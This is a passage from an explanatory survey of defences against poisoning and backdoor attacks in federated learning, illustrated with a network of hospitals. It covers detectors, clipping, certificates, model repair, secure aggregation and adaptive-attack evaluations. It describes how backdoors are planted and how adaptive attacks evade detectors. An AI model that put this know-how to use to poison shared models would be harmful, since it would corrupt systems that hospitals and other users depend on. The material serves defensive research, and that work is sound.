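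FoolsGold did much better against an attack that alters only parameters the previous round's aggregate had changed relatively little. The attack's success rate fell from 77% to 1.5%. Xu and colleagues explain that this restriction makes the malicious updates more alike, which is what FoolsGold is designed to detect. Malicious clients may therefore be easier to catch if they all confine their changes to the same part of the model. In deep networks, however, FoolsGold compares only the final layer, so a shared change in an earlier layer would show up only if it also affected the final one.

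### Clients outside the majority

*FLAME* (2021) makes the opposite assumption, that the honest clients are the ones that resemble each other. Krum's distance score relies on the same assumption, but Krum needs f as an input, whereas FLAME uses a clustering algorithm to determine how many clients to exclude.

The algorithm, HDBSCAN, uses the distances between all pairs of updates to join them into a tree with the shortest links that connect them all. It then merges them into groups along these links, starting with the closest pair. Any group that contains at least N/2 + 1 of the N clients is a candidate. The server keeps the candidate with the most even density and labels every client outside it as noise.

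With 20 hospitals, the group must have at least 11 members, so the server may exclude up to nine, even if they are honest. If 11 hospitals use one make of scanner and nine use another, the updates may form two groups, and the server may discard all nine updates from hospitals with the second make although nobody has attacked. The server also accepts a malicious client's update if it lies inside the majority group.

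This presumption failed badly when Fung and colleagues ran Multi-Krum on clients that each held a different digit. The honest updates were far apart and the sybils' were close together, so Multi-Krum removed honest clients. Xu and colleagues also found Multi-Krum worse than no defence, with the backdoor working on 96% of marked images, compared with 86% under plain averaging. In FLAME, a tight group of attackers can't form the chosen cluster alone if they are a minority, but they could still enter it together with the honest clients closest to them.

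### The direction in which updates differ most

Malicious clients who want to shift the average have to pull it in some direction together. Their updates then lie to one side of the honest ones, and the whole set is stretched along that line. DnC, short for "divide and conquer", searches for the line. Let x̄ be the average update and v the direction, of length 1, in which the updates vary most. The score is

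score(i) = ((x_i − x̄)·v)²

The product in the outer brackets is the distance along v between update i and the average. The server removes the updates with the highest scores, and it needs an estimate of f to decide how many to remove.

Finding v for more than a million parameters takes a lot of memory and computing time, so DnC uses a random sample of the coordinates. It can repeat the search with new samples and keep only the clients that pass every time. The sample size affects which attacks DnC can find. Suppose the server samples 10,000 of the digit-reading network's 1,663,370 parameters. On average, the sample includes 19 of the 3,137 parameters that belong to a neuron in the 512-neuron layer. A channel in the first layer has only 26 parameters, and about 85% of samples would miss all of them.

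The score does not distinguish an attack from an ordinary difference between clients. For example, 15 of 20 honest hospitals might use one make of scanner and five another, so that their updates differ mainly along the line between the two groups. If the groups are a distance D apart, the 15 lie 0.25D from the average and the five lie 0.75D from it. The score squares these distances, so the five score nine times as high as the 15. A server that expects four malicious clients would remove four of these five honest hospitals.

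Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning*, tested DnC and several other defences. 20% of clients were malicious and ran untargeted attacks designed to do as much damage as possible while passing for honest updates. One of the four datasets, FEMNIST, contains letters and digits handwritten by 3,400 people, so its data is naturally heterogeneous. On FEMNIST, the model trained with DnC reached 82.0% accuracy without an attack. When the attacker could see the honest updates, the two most damaging attacks reduced this to 36.6% and 6.9%. On a simpler set of handwritten digits, accuracy never fell below 93.7%. Yan and colleagues were promoting their own detector and used DnC with default settings, so a better-tuned version might do less badly. But the gap between the two datasets is what one would expect if DnC can't tell unusual clients from malicious ones.

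### Agreement with a small trusted dataset

All the detectors so far rely on the clients themselves to show what an honest update looks like. In *FLTrust* (2020) the server has its own standard. It collects a small set of clean training examples and in each round computes an update s from them, as if it were a client. It then scores every client's update by its direction:

trust(i) = max(0, cos(x_i, s))

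An update that is perpendicular to the server's update s, or points away from it, gets a trust score of zero and is excluded from the average. The server rescales the remaining updates to the length of s, so that no client can gain influence by sending large numbers, and then averages them, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose that in the earlier toy round, with honest clients A and B and malicious client C, the server's own update is (+0.20, −0.10), which has a length of 0.22.

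| Client | Update | Cosine with the server's update | Trust score | Update after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (+0.10, −0.10) | 0.95 | 0.95 | (+0.16, −0.16) |
| B | (+0.20, 0.00) | 0.89 | 0.89 | (+0.22, 0.00) |
| C, malicious | (−51.2, +50.6) | −0.95 | 0 | – |
| C, honest | (0.00, +0.10) | −0.45 | 0 | – |

The weighted average of A and B is (+0.19, −0.08), and the malicious client has no influence on it. The last row shows the update C sent in the version of the round where it was honest, which also scores zero. Training on C's data raised the second parameter, while training on the server's data lowered it, and FLTrust treats this difference as a sign of malice.

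The choice of trusted examples therefore matters. If the server collects its trusted scans from two or three large hospitals, a clinic with different patients may send updates that point away from s in every round, and so never contribute. Yan and colleagues make this objection and add that a small dataset can hardly represent all the unusual clients when data are heterogeneous.

*FLTrust* reports that, in tests on six datasets, its method could train models as good as those from plain averaging without an attack, even when a large share of clients were malicious and adapted their attack to the defence. Later tests by Yan and colleagues were less favourable. On FEMNIST, with 20% malicious clients, the worst attack reduced accuracy from 82.4% to 71.5%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 46.4%. FLTrust did stop a backdoor attack in which malicious clients amplify their updates. The attack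 worked on 0% of the targeted digits and 2.5% of the targeted photographs. The rescaling probably helped by removing the amplification.

A server with trusted data can also test each client's model on them. *PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of detector. Performance-based detectors exclude models that make too many errors on the trusted examples, or updates that make the global model worse. Entropy-based detectors exclude models that spread their predictions over many labels (high entropy). Models with made-up parameters do this, whereas a model that has really trained on data tends to favour one label clearly. Both kinds of detector can exclude a client whose data are rare. For example, a model trained mostly on children's scans may do badly, or be unsure, on a test set of adults. Backdoors are likely to pass both kinds of test, because the tests use only ordinary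 examples.

### Consistency from round to round

A server can compare each client with its own past, so that it doesn't punish clients for being different from others. *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (Al Mallah, López and colleagues, 2021) proposes a defence called attestedFL, based on the reasoning that an honest client is always training towards something, even if its data are unusual, while a client that makes up its updates to cause as much disruption as possible isn't training at all. AttestedFL checks whether a client's model converges towards the global model over time, how the angle between its successive updates changes, and whether its model keeps improving on a set of test examples. The server removes clients that don't appear to be training, and doesn't need to estimate how many are malicious.

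FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its past updates. It scores each client by the gap between the predicted update and the one the client sends, relative to other clients' gaps and averaged over recent rounds. The server divides the clients into two groups by score and treats the group with the larger gaps as malicious. An honest client may be put in that group if its data change suddenly, for instance when a hospital replaces its scanner.

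In experiments by Yan and colleagues, FLDetector evidently had trouble with heterogeneous data, although in principle such a detector should cope, because it judges each client only against itself. The experiments used two untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with 20% malicious clients. When all clients' data came from the same source, the models trained with FLDetector reached 63.8% and 51.8% accuracy. In a strongly heterogeneous version, where most of the images of each class went to one group of clients, they reached 35.4% and 1.8%. The 1.8% may reflect a fault in that run, since random guessing among ten equally common classes would give 10%, but accuracy was also poor under the other attack.

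Backdoor attackers pose a more basic problem because their updates can be as consistent as honest ones. Al Mallah and colleagues point out that such an attacker does train towards a fixed goal, round after round, and they designed attestedFL only for untargeted attacks.

### Sending clients a probe

All of these methods examine updates after they arrive. In Yan and colleagues' detector, RECESS, the server instead tests clients by sending them slightly altered updates. Yan and colleagues assume that an honest client will keep moving towards what suits its own data, while an attacker who calculates harmful updates from other clients' updates will respond erratically.

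1. The server takes the client's last update, scales it to a length of 1 and turns its direction slightly, by up to about 18 degrees. It sends the result back as if it were the combined update of the round.
2. The client trains from there and returns a new update r. The server computes S, the cosine similarity between the probe and r.
3. The abnormality of the client is −S·‖r‖ if S is negative, and −S/‖r‖ otherwise. A long response against the direction of the probe gives a high positive value, and a short one in the same direction gives a negative value.
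4. Each client starts with a trust of 1. The server subtracts 0.1 times the abnormality after each probe, and excludes the client when its trust reaches zero. It adds trust only after a long run of good responses, such as ten in a row, so that attackers can't quickly earn it back.

For example, a response with S at −0.5 and a length of 4 has an abnormality of 2, which lowers the client's trust from 1 to 0.8. The server excludes the client after five such responses. Until then the client keeps much of its influence, because the server weights each update in proportion to e raised to the client's trust. A client with a trust of 0.2 still has 45% of the weight of one with a trust of 1.

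On FEMNIST, the model trained with RECESS reached 82.3% accuracy without an attack. Under the five attacks, it reached between 79.6% and 81.5% when the attacker saw the honest updates, and between 77.5% and 80.5% when the attacker didn't. In the strongly heterogeneous test where FLDetector failed, RECESS reached 60.2% and 58.4%. These results, reported by the method's developers, support comparing each client with itself, though the choice of comparison seems to matter.

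An honest client could still lose trust if its updates vary a lot from round to round, for instance because it has little data. Yan and colleagues found that deducting trust in larger steps speeds up detection but makes honest clients more likely to be penalised. They chose the 0.1 step as a compromise.

RECESS also fails when its assumption about the attacker is wrong. Yan and colleagues tested it against the amplified backdoor that FLTrust had stopped, and the backdoor worked on 100% of the targeted inputs in both datasets. When they replaced the trust-weighted average with the median, the success rate fell to zero.

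The server also makes no progress on the model in rounds that it uses for probing. Ten such rounds, out of 500 to 1,500 in total, were enough in most of the tests. But when the attacker tried to recognise probes and behaved well while they lasted, accuracy on FEMNIST was only 34.6% with ten probing rounds, and bringing it back to 80.1% took 200. Yan and colleagues also argue that real clients often take part just once, so an attacker has no time to build up trust. But then the server would also have no time to send ten probes.

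### When clients start from different versions of the model

Federated averaging makes fast clients wait for slow ones. In semi-asynchronous training, the server instead collects updates as they come in and combines them when it has enough, or after a fixed time. A slow client may then send an update computed from a global model that is three rounds old.

Honest updates therefore differ even more than they would from heterogeneous data alone. Pang and colleagues compared the updates in a single round without an attack and found them more widely scattered than in ordinary training, even though all the clients' data came from the same source. This makes a malicious update harder to detect by similarity. If the server tightens its cut-off in response, it risks excluding the slowest clients, whose updates are the most out of date. Among hospitals, those could be the ones with the oldest computers.

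Detectors for ordinary training can run in semi-asynchronous systems, but in August 2025 Pang and colleagues knew of none designed for such systems. Their attack got past detectors based on similarity, performance and entropy, which they take as evidence that existing methods provide a false sense of security there.

### Checking directions and signs together

AlignIns, the detector that Xu and colleagues propose, combines two scores. The first is the cosine similarity between a client's update and the current parameters of the global model. For the second, the server determines whether most clients' updates would raise or lower each parameter, then calculates how many of the largest 30% of entries in a client's update, by magnitude, agree with the majority, as a share. The server ignores the smaller entries because there are so many of them that they would drown out the important ones.

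In the digit-reading network, the largest 30% are 499,011 entries. If 300,000 of these agree with the majority, the client's sign score is 0.60. The server converts each score into a distance from the middle of the group:

z = (client's score − median score) / standard deviation of the scores

If the median is 0.66 and the standard deviation is 0.04, this client's z is −1.5. By default, AlignIns excludes every client whose z is above 1 or below −1 on either score, so it excludes this one, and it would also exclude a client that agrees with the majority too closely. The server then shortens any remaining update longer than the median length and takes the average.

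AlignIns can therefore detect malicious updates whether they are more alike or less alike than honest ones, as long as their scores are unusually high or low. This makes it more general than FoolsGold or FLAME, but its cut-off is severe. If honest scores followed a normal distribution, 32% would lie more than one standard deviation from the median. With two unrelated scores, the server would exclude 53% of its clients in each round even without an attack.

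Some of that loss shows up in accuracy. With heterogeneous data and no attack, AlignIns reached 83.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.1% for plain averaging. On CIFAR-100, it reached 59.2%, compared with 63.3%. These are averages over all classes, and a client with rare data that falls outside the cut-off in every round would lose much more than four points on its own cases.

In return, AlignIns stopped the backdoors that other detectors missed. With four malicious clients among 20 and heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, the backdoor worked on 1.7% of marked images, compared with 83% under FoolsGold. A server that knew which clients were malicious and excluded them would have got 1.8%, which isn't zero because any model mislabels a few images. In the phone-like simulation, with the same kind of data, the backdoor worked on 1.9%. The mathematical guarantee for AlignIns applies when fewer than a third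 of clients are malicious.

The result depends heavily on the cut-off. At two standard deviations instead of one, the same backdoor worked on 57% of marked images. But a stricter cut-off can also help an attack. When Xu and colleagues halved the cut-off for the cosine score alone, the success rate of another attack, which keeps malicious updates close to the global model, rose from 2.3% to 63.6%. Presumably the server then excluded so many honest clients that the malicious ones it had missed made up a larger part of the average. An operator who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to find the right cut-off.

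Xu and colleagues also switched off parts of the method to see which of them stopped the backdoor. With heterogeneous data, the backdoor worked on 94% of marked images when the server used only the sign score, 78% when it used only the cosine score, and 47% when it used both. The success rate fell to 1.7% only when the server also shortened the long updates that had passed inspection.

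## Can the damage be limited without finding who caused it?

AlignIns excludes suspicious updates and also shortens long ones. The server can shorten updates without deciding which clients are malicious, because it treats every update the same way. Several other defences also tolerate malicious clients, either by limiting what each client can contribute or by repairing the model afterwards.

### Clipping and noise

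The norm of an update is its length, ‖Δ_k‖. In norm clipping, the server chooses a maximum length M and scales down every update that exceeds it:

clipped update = Δ_k / max(1, ‖Δ_k‖/M)

This version of clipping measures an update's length from zero, whereas centred clipping measures it from the previous round's result. In the toy round, setting M to 0.2 again shortens only the update from client C, which is malicious. The average, weighted by the amount of data each client has, is then (+0.11, −0.05), almost the same as the (+0.12, −0.05) of the all-honest round.

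If f of n equally weighted clients are malicious and all push in the same direction, their contribution to the average is at most

f·M/n

With ten malicious clients among 50 and M at 3, this is 0.6. The result can differ by up to twice that, 1.2, from what it would have been had those ten clients been honest, because their honest updates might have pointed the opposite way. The limit doesn't depend on the number of parameters, or on whether the attacker spreads the change over the whole model or confines it to a few neurons.

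In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested clipping on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The backdoor was meant to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. One client in every round was malicious and knew the clipping bound M. Setting M to 3, which limited this client's contribution to 0.1, stopped the attack and hardly changed accuracy on the main task. The backdoor still worked when M was 5. In most rounds, about 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the bound had to be fairly close to the length of honest updates.

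The server can also add a small random number to every parameter. The idea comes from differential privacy, which uses noise to hide whether any one client took part. Sun and colleagues used much less noise than privacy would require. With M at 5, the noise weakened the backdoor without much loss of overall accuracy. They give no rule for choosing M or the amount of noise. It is also unclear how much noise they used, because the text gives 0.025 as the variance but a graph gives it as the standard deviation, which would make the noise about six times weaker.

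Clipping and noise worked less well on text than on digits. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the digit test and found that an M of 5 with noise cut the backdoor's success rate to 16%. On Reddit comments, clipping alone left three backdoors working 60% to 70% of the time, and adding noise lowered two of these rates by only about five points. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, clipping and noise together left a success rate of 35%.

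A fixed M also becomes looser as training goes on, because honest updates get shorter. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, set M in each round to 1.5 times the median length of the updates, which gave values between 0.24 and 0.86 on handwritten digits. With this bound, one malicious client among 30 could not make the model read ordinary 7s as 1s, even by taking part in every round, but with eight malicious clients the attack worked more than half the time.

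Rare inputs were much harder to protect. When a malicious client took part in every round and targeted European-style 7s, which few honest clients had, the success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds. A similar attack on photographs of one airline's planes took 500 rounds. Lycklama and colleagues explain that a model has to memorise rare examples to do well on unusual inputs, and few honest clients have the data to correct a false example. Adding an artificial mark to common images had the same effect as choosing rare ones.

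Attacks that require taking part repeatedly are considered unlikely among phones, which seldom do so. Hospitals take part repeatedly, so clipping protects them far less against a backdoor that affects only rare cases.

### Certificates for single predictions

Clipping limits how far the parameters move, but a small movement may still change the label the model gives an input. A certificate is a proof, for one input at a time, that an attack within stated limits can't change that label. The label may still be wrong, since a model trained without an attack also makes mistakes.

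Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, obtain certificates from clipping and noise, but they apply both to the global model instead of the updates:

1. After averaging the updates, the server scales down the global model's parameters if their total length exceeds a limit ρ. In every round except the last, it then adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each parameter.
2. After the last round, it makes 1,000 copies of the model with different noise. The copies vote on the label of each input, a technique called smoothing.
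3. From the shares of the vote, it calculates how large a change to the malicious clients' training examples the label would withstand. This limit is the certified radius.

In simplified notation, the formula is

radius² = −ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²) · σ² / (2·R·L²·S·C)

Here p_A and p_B are cautious estimates of the winning label's and the runner-up's shares of the vote, and R is the number of malicious clients. L measures how much the gradient changes when the data changes. S grows with the malicious clients' weight, the share of their examples that are poisoned, and the factor by which they amplify their updates. C shrinks with every round of honest training after the attack.

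Changing the shares from 70% and 10% to 90% and 5% raises the logarithmic term from 0.32 to 0.75, which makes the radius about one and a half times as large. More noise also increases the radius, but Xie and colleagues found that it lowers accuracy.

The certificate guarantees that the label is the same as it would have been if the malicious clients had trained on clean data. This holds only if they changed each poisoned example by less than the radius, attacked together in a single round, and computed their updates by normal training before amplifying them. The proof also requires a convex error surface, which has no separate valleys. Xie and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression, a simple model without hidden neurons, so their certificates don't apply to deep networks.

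These conditions exclude clients that make up their updates or change their data without limit. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore puts CRFL's certified accuracy at zero if even one client is malicious. In FLCert's own method, the server divides the clients into N groups using a fixed function of their user IDs and trains a separate model for each group. The models then vote on every input.

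A malicious client belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one vote. At worst, the vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If label y wins with n_y votes and the runner-up z has n_z, the number of malicious clients that the label withstands is

m* = (n_y − n_z − t)/2, rounded down

where t is 1 if a tie would go to z and 0 if it would go to y.

For example, suppose 20 hospitals form ten groups. Eight of the ten models label a scan "tumour", two label it "no tumour", and ties go to "no tumour". Then m* is (8 − 2 − 1)/2 = 2.5, rounded down to 2. The table shows the worst case, with each malicious hospital in a different group.

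| Malicious hospitals | Votes for "tumour" | Votes for "no tumour" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | Tumour |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | Tumour |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | Tumour |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | No tumour |

If the vote on another scan were six to four, m* would be zero, and one malicious hospital could change the label. The models would probably disagree more often on scans of unusual patients, so the certificates for those scans would tend to be weaker.

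FLCert certifies that up to m* malicious clients can't change the label, whatever they send. The proof doesn't depend on what the updates contain, so it also covers a change confined to a few neurons from a secret random start. It assumes that clients can't change their IDs to choose a group and that the server fixes the random choices made in training. The same calculation works on the votes the server actually sees. If the lead in those votes is large enough to withstand m malicious clients, m malicious clients can't have produced it.

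With 1,000 clients, 500 groups and evenly divided data, FLCert reached a certified accuracy of 81% on handwritten digits against 100 malicious clients. This means it labelled 81% of the test digits correctly, and no attack by 100 clients could change those labels. Each of these labels needed a lead of about 200 votes out of 500. On heterogeneous data, certified accuracy was 74%.

The drawback is that each model learns from very few clients, on average two in this test. Without an attack, a single global model was more accurate. Using more groups protects against more malicious clients but lowers accuracy further, and 20 hospitals that split into ten pairs would lose much of the benefit of training together. Clients needn't do more work than usual, because a group's model took fewer than 100 rounds to train, compared with about 1,000 for the single model. But the server has to store 500 models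 and run all of them for every prediction.

A second version of FLCert draws overlapping groups of clients at random, and its certificates have a small chance of being wrong. In a test with 30 smartphone users and 500 groups of two, some labels withstood up to eight malicious clients. Each user had to help train about 33 models.

### Repairing the model after training

An operator may discover an attack only after training, or may want to clean a model as a precaution. Pruning removes neurons that a backdoor might be using. The server runs clean examples through the model, finds the neurons that respond least, and sets their output to zero, stopping when accuracy on the clean examples starts to fall. The reasoning is that a backdoor uses capacity that ordinary inputs leave idle, which Sun and colleagues mention as a conjecture. (If it is right, the same ranking might help a defender predict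 which neurons an attacker will choose.)

Pruning needs little computation because it involves no training. But a neuron that responds only to a rare disease will also be inactive on most clean scans, so pruning may remove what the model has learned from unusual patients. Pruning also misses a backdoor in neurons that ordinary inputs activate.

The server can fine-tune the finished model, training it further on its own clean data so that the backdoor gradually fades. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that this took about 1,000 clean examples on handwritten digits. The repaired model made many more errors when those examples contained the ten digits in different proportions from the clients' data. A server that coordinates hospitals may not have a comparable set of clean scans.

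If the operator knows which clients were malicious, it can exclude them and train again from the beginning. This gives a clean model, but every remaining client has to repeat all its work. FedRecover avoids most of this by keeping every update and every version of the global model from the original training. The server starts again without the malicious clients and estimates what each remaining client would now send:

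estimated update = stored update + H·(recovered model − original model)

In this method, an update is the client's gradient. H describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change, and the server approximates it from earlier rounds. Suppose a client's stored gradient for one parameter was 0.50 when the parameter was 2.0, and the gradient rises by 0.2 for each unit increase in the parameter. If the parameter is now 1.5 in the recovered model, the server estimates the gradient as 0.50 + 0.2·(−0.5) = 0.40.

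Errors in these estimates would build up, so the server requests real updates from the clients in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that and in the last five. It also requests a real update from any client whose estimated update has an unusually large entry. Over 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule requires real updates in about 220.

In one test where 40 of 100 clients were malicious, a backdoor worked on all marked digits even though the server used the trimmed mean. FedRecover reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on ordinary digits. Complete retraining gave the same figures, but FedRecover required 88% less work from the clients. It also did about as well as retraining when the list of malicious clients was partly wrong, except when the server used plain averaging and the list missed at least 40% of the malicious clients.

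The server, however, needs a lot of storage. The tests used up to 200 GB, and Cao and colleagues estimate about 100 TB for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds. The stored updates are also a privacy risk if someone breaks into the server later.

### Why secure aggregation hides the evidence

With secure aggregation, the server never has individual updates to store. Each client adds a random number, called a mask, to every entry of its update before sending it. The clients generate the masks so that they cancel when the server adds the updates together.

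Suppose three clients hold the numbers 3, 5 and 4, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. Their masks are 62, 81 and 57, which add up to 200 and therefore count as zero. The clients send 65, 86 and 61. These add up to 212, so the server obtains 12, the correct sum of 3, 5 and 4. Each masked number on its own could stand for any value from 0 to 99. (If a client loses its connection halfway through, the others help the server to remove the masks that no longer cancel.)

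Suppose the third client is malicious and uses 50 instead of 4. It sends 7, because 50 + 57 is 107, and the server obtains 58. The server may notice that the sum is too large, but it can't tell from 65, 86 and 7 which client is responsible. A detector that compares updates wouldn't help, because it would be comparing random numbers.

In principle, the clients and the server could use general-purpose cryptography to run detectors, the median or Krum on hidden values, but Lycklama and colleagues consider the overhead prohibitive. CRFL doesn't need to see individual updates because it alters only the combined model. FLCert can use secure aggregation within each group if it averages the group's updates, though the sum of two clients' updates hides little about either of them. Norm clipping needs the length of each update, and the server can't rely on malicious clients to shorten their own updates.

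### Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

Clients can, however, use two cryptographic tools to prove that an update is short enough without revealing it. A commitment is a code that hides a number but prevents the client from changing it later. A zero-knowledge proof lets the server verify a statement about the number, for example that it lies between −1 and 1, without learning anything else.

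RoFL combines these tools with secure aggregation:

1. Each client sends commitments to the entries of its update.
2. It proves that the whole update is no longer than M (an L2 bound), or that no single entry exceeds a limit (an L∞ bound).
3. The server checks the proof. If it fails, the server discards the update and flags the client as corrupt.
4. The server checks that the masks really cancel. Otherwise a client could prove that its update was small and then spoil the sum with a false mask.

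The server also needs a value for M. Clients can report the lengths of their updates, which reveals little about their data, and the server can use the median. Clients don't need to prove that their reports are true, because the median withstands false reports from a minority.

The main difficulty is the size of the updates. For an L∞ bound on the digit-reading network, each client must prove that 1,663,370 hidden numbers all lie within a range. RoFL uses a type of proof whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of checks, and it also reduces the number of checks.

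*EIFFeL* (2021) allows any test of a single update that the server can state in advance, not only a limit on the update's length. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, it trained a digit-reading model to the same accuracy as training without an attack, at 2.4 seconds per round. In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) report under 80 seconds of computation per client for inputs with 250,000 entries. If the time grew in proportion to the number of entries, the digit-reading network would take up to nine minutes per client in every round. Hospitals could probably manage this, but it would strain phones.

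More recent work deals with clients and servers that disrupt the protocol itself. One version of ACORN still delivers the sum of the valid updates when some clients misbehave, but the number of rounds of communication grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. *Armadillo* gives a similar guarantee in a fixed number of rounds, and it can check both L2 and L∞ bounds. In *SCIF*, Su, Bangalore and colleagues (2025) consider systems in which several servers share the work and some may be malicious. They point out that earlier protocols of this kind still protect privacy in that case, but may no longer ensure that the inputs are valid.

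A proof that an update is shorter than M gives the server the same protection as clipping, with the same weakness. The malicious client that slowly taught the model to misread European-style 7s kept its updates within the bound, so it could have supplied a valid proof in every round.

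## How well do these defences hold up when tested hard?

Researchers who propose a defence usually also choose the attacks used to test it, and an attack that ignores the defence is easy to stop. An adaptive test is harder because the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Most defences have done badly in such tests since 2020. But the tests typically give the attacker control of at least a fifth of the clients, and some researchers doubt that anyone could control so many in a real system.

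### Attacks that take the defence into account

In 2020, Fang and colleagues introduced a general method for tailoring an untargeted attack to the server's aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced stronger attacks in 2021. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, reran these attacks and added one of their own. They simulated 1,200 honest clients and 240 malicious ones, and the server picked a tenth of them at random each round.

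The attackers from 2020 and 2021 could see every honest client's update, and in some attacks also knew the aggregation rule. The 2024 attacker saw only the global model and didn't know which defence the server was using. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 photographs that the finished model mislabelled. Random guessing would mislabel 90%.

| Defence | No attack | 2020 attack | Worst 2021 attack | 2024 attack |
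|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 35 | 44 | 45 | 90 |
| Median | 34 | 52 | 55 | 90 |
| Trimmed mean | 35 | 50 | 53 | 90 |
| Norm clipping | 35 | 58 | 63 | 90 |
| FLTrust | 35 | 33 | 47 | 89 |
| FLAME | 38 | 38 | 43 | 80 |
| FLCert | 38 | 38 | 38 | 90 |
| FLDetector | 34 | 34 | 90 | 90 |

The 2020 attack did almost nothing against the four newest defences. One of them, FLDetector, failed completely against the 2021 attacks, and all eight failed against the 2024 attack. Across five datasets and nine aggregation methods (the eight defences and the plain average), the 2024 attack left the model at or near random guessing in 29 of 45 cases. The best result was FLAME's on a dataset of shopping records, where the error rate rose from 12% to 28%. Keeping the choice of defence secret would not have protected the server.

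FLCert's failure doesn't contradict its proof. The server divided the clients into ten groups, so a certificate could cover at most five malicious clients, but there were 240.

According to Yue and colleagues, one reason defences keep failing like this is that many of them rely on a hidden assumption about the attack, even though they supposedly need no knowledge of it. A defence that checks the length of updates, for example, assumes that attackers change the length. Xie and colleagues also designed new defences against their own attack. One had only limited effect, and they got past the others by adjusting the attack, which remained almost as effective.

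Two details make the 2024 result less alarming for some systems. When Xie and colleagues reduced the number of malicious clients to 60, or 5% of the number of honest ones, Multi-Krum and FLAME still withstood the attack on CIFAR-10, although the other six defences failed. An operator would also notice a model that mislabels nine out of ten photographs and could go back to an earlier version, though this wouldn't reveal which clients to exclude.

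### How many clients an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the usual tests assume far too strong an attacker. Earlier work on untargeted attacks assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. For large systems of phones, they consider at most 0.1% realistic for data poisoning and at most 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device. They took these limits from surveys and from discussions among specialists, so the figures are informed judgements, not measurements.

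Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. At the $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume, that would cost over $6 billion. Controlling 0.01% would take 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million, before the cost of taking over their software and keeping the attack hidden. The researchers add that anyone with such access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

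They then tested attacks at these shares, including improved ones of their own, on a server that used plain averaging.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

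Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. The first column of attacks supports this, but the second doesn't really. Compromising one client in 10,000 cut the handwriting model's accuracy by ten percentage points. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a loss of three to seven points significant for a commercial service.

The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With a robust rule in place, attacks by 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Norm clipping protected the model as well as more elaborate rules did. Limiting how many examples each client could contribute was enough to protect against data poisoning.

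Elaborate defences also reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. On CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data and 1,000 clients, plain averaging, norm clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6%. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, the median 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1%, CRFL 64.1% and Krum 46.9%. An operator who expects few malicious clients would lose more accuracy by using Krum than from any of the attacks in the table.

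### Small systems and fake clients

Later work has accepted this argument only for the largest systems. In *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023) agree that poisoning Gboard or Siri would be very expensive. But they point out that developers can build small and medium-sized systems with free software libraries, and that attackers can poison these effectively, for instance by taking over the network connections between clients and server. Two of these researchers also worked on the earlier paper.

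Xie and colleagues agree that breaking into a large share of real phones is unaffordable, but argue that an attacker can avoid that cost by registering simulated phones instead. Shejwalkar and colleagues had ruled this out by assumption, arguing that a provider that can't keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it uses federated learning.

Each position makes sense for a different size of system. An attacker would need 50 million fake phones to make up 5% of a billion clients, which a provider ought to notice, but only 60 to make up 5% of a system with 1,200 users. How closely the provider checks who may join therefore matters as much as the aggregation rule, and a small provider is likely to have fewer ways to check.

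In a group of 20 hospitals, a single malicious member is 5% of the clients, so a share as small as 0.01% is impossible. Fake members are unlikely because the hospitals know one another, but an intruder in one hospital's network would control that 5%, the share at which six of the eight defences failed on CIFAR-10. The defences might not fail among hospitals, since Xie and colleagues simulated over a thousand clients with a small random selection in each round. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested data poisoning in groups of this kind and found it completely ineffective, even against plain averaging.

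### Flaws in the usual tests

Khan and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 50 papers that propose defences, all from the preceding five years. They looked at how researchers chose the dataset, the way of dividing it among clients, the attacks and the training method.

Most of the papers used MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and 30% based most of their conclusions on it alone. MNIST is so easy that a model can learn it despite considerable interference. Khan and colleagues showed this by testing the trimmed mean against the 2020 attack, with 20% of clients malicious. On MNIST, accuracy fell by at most two points, from 98.7%, which on its own would have suggested that the trimmed mean works. But accuracy fell from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10.

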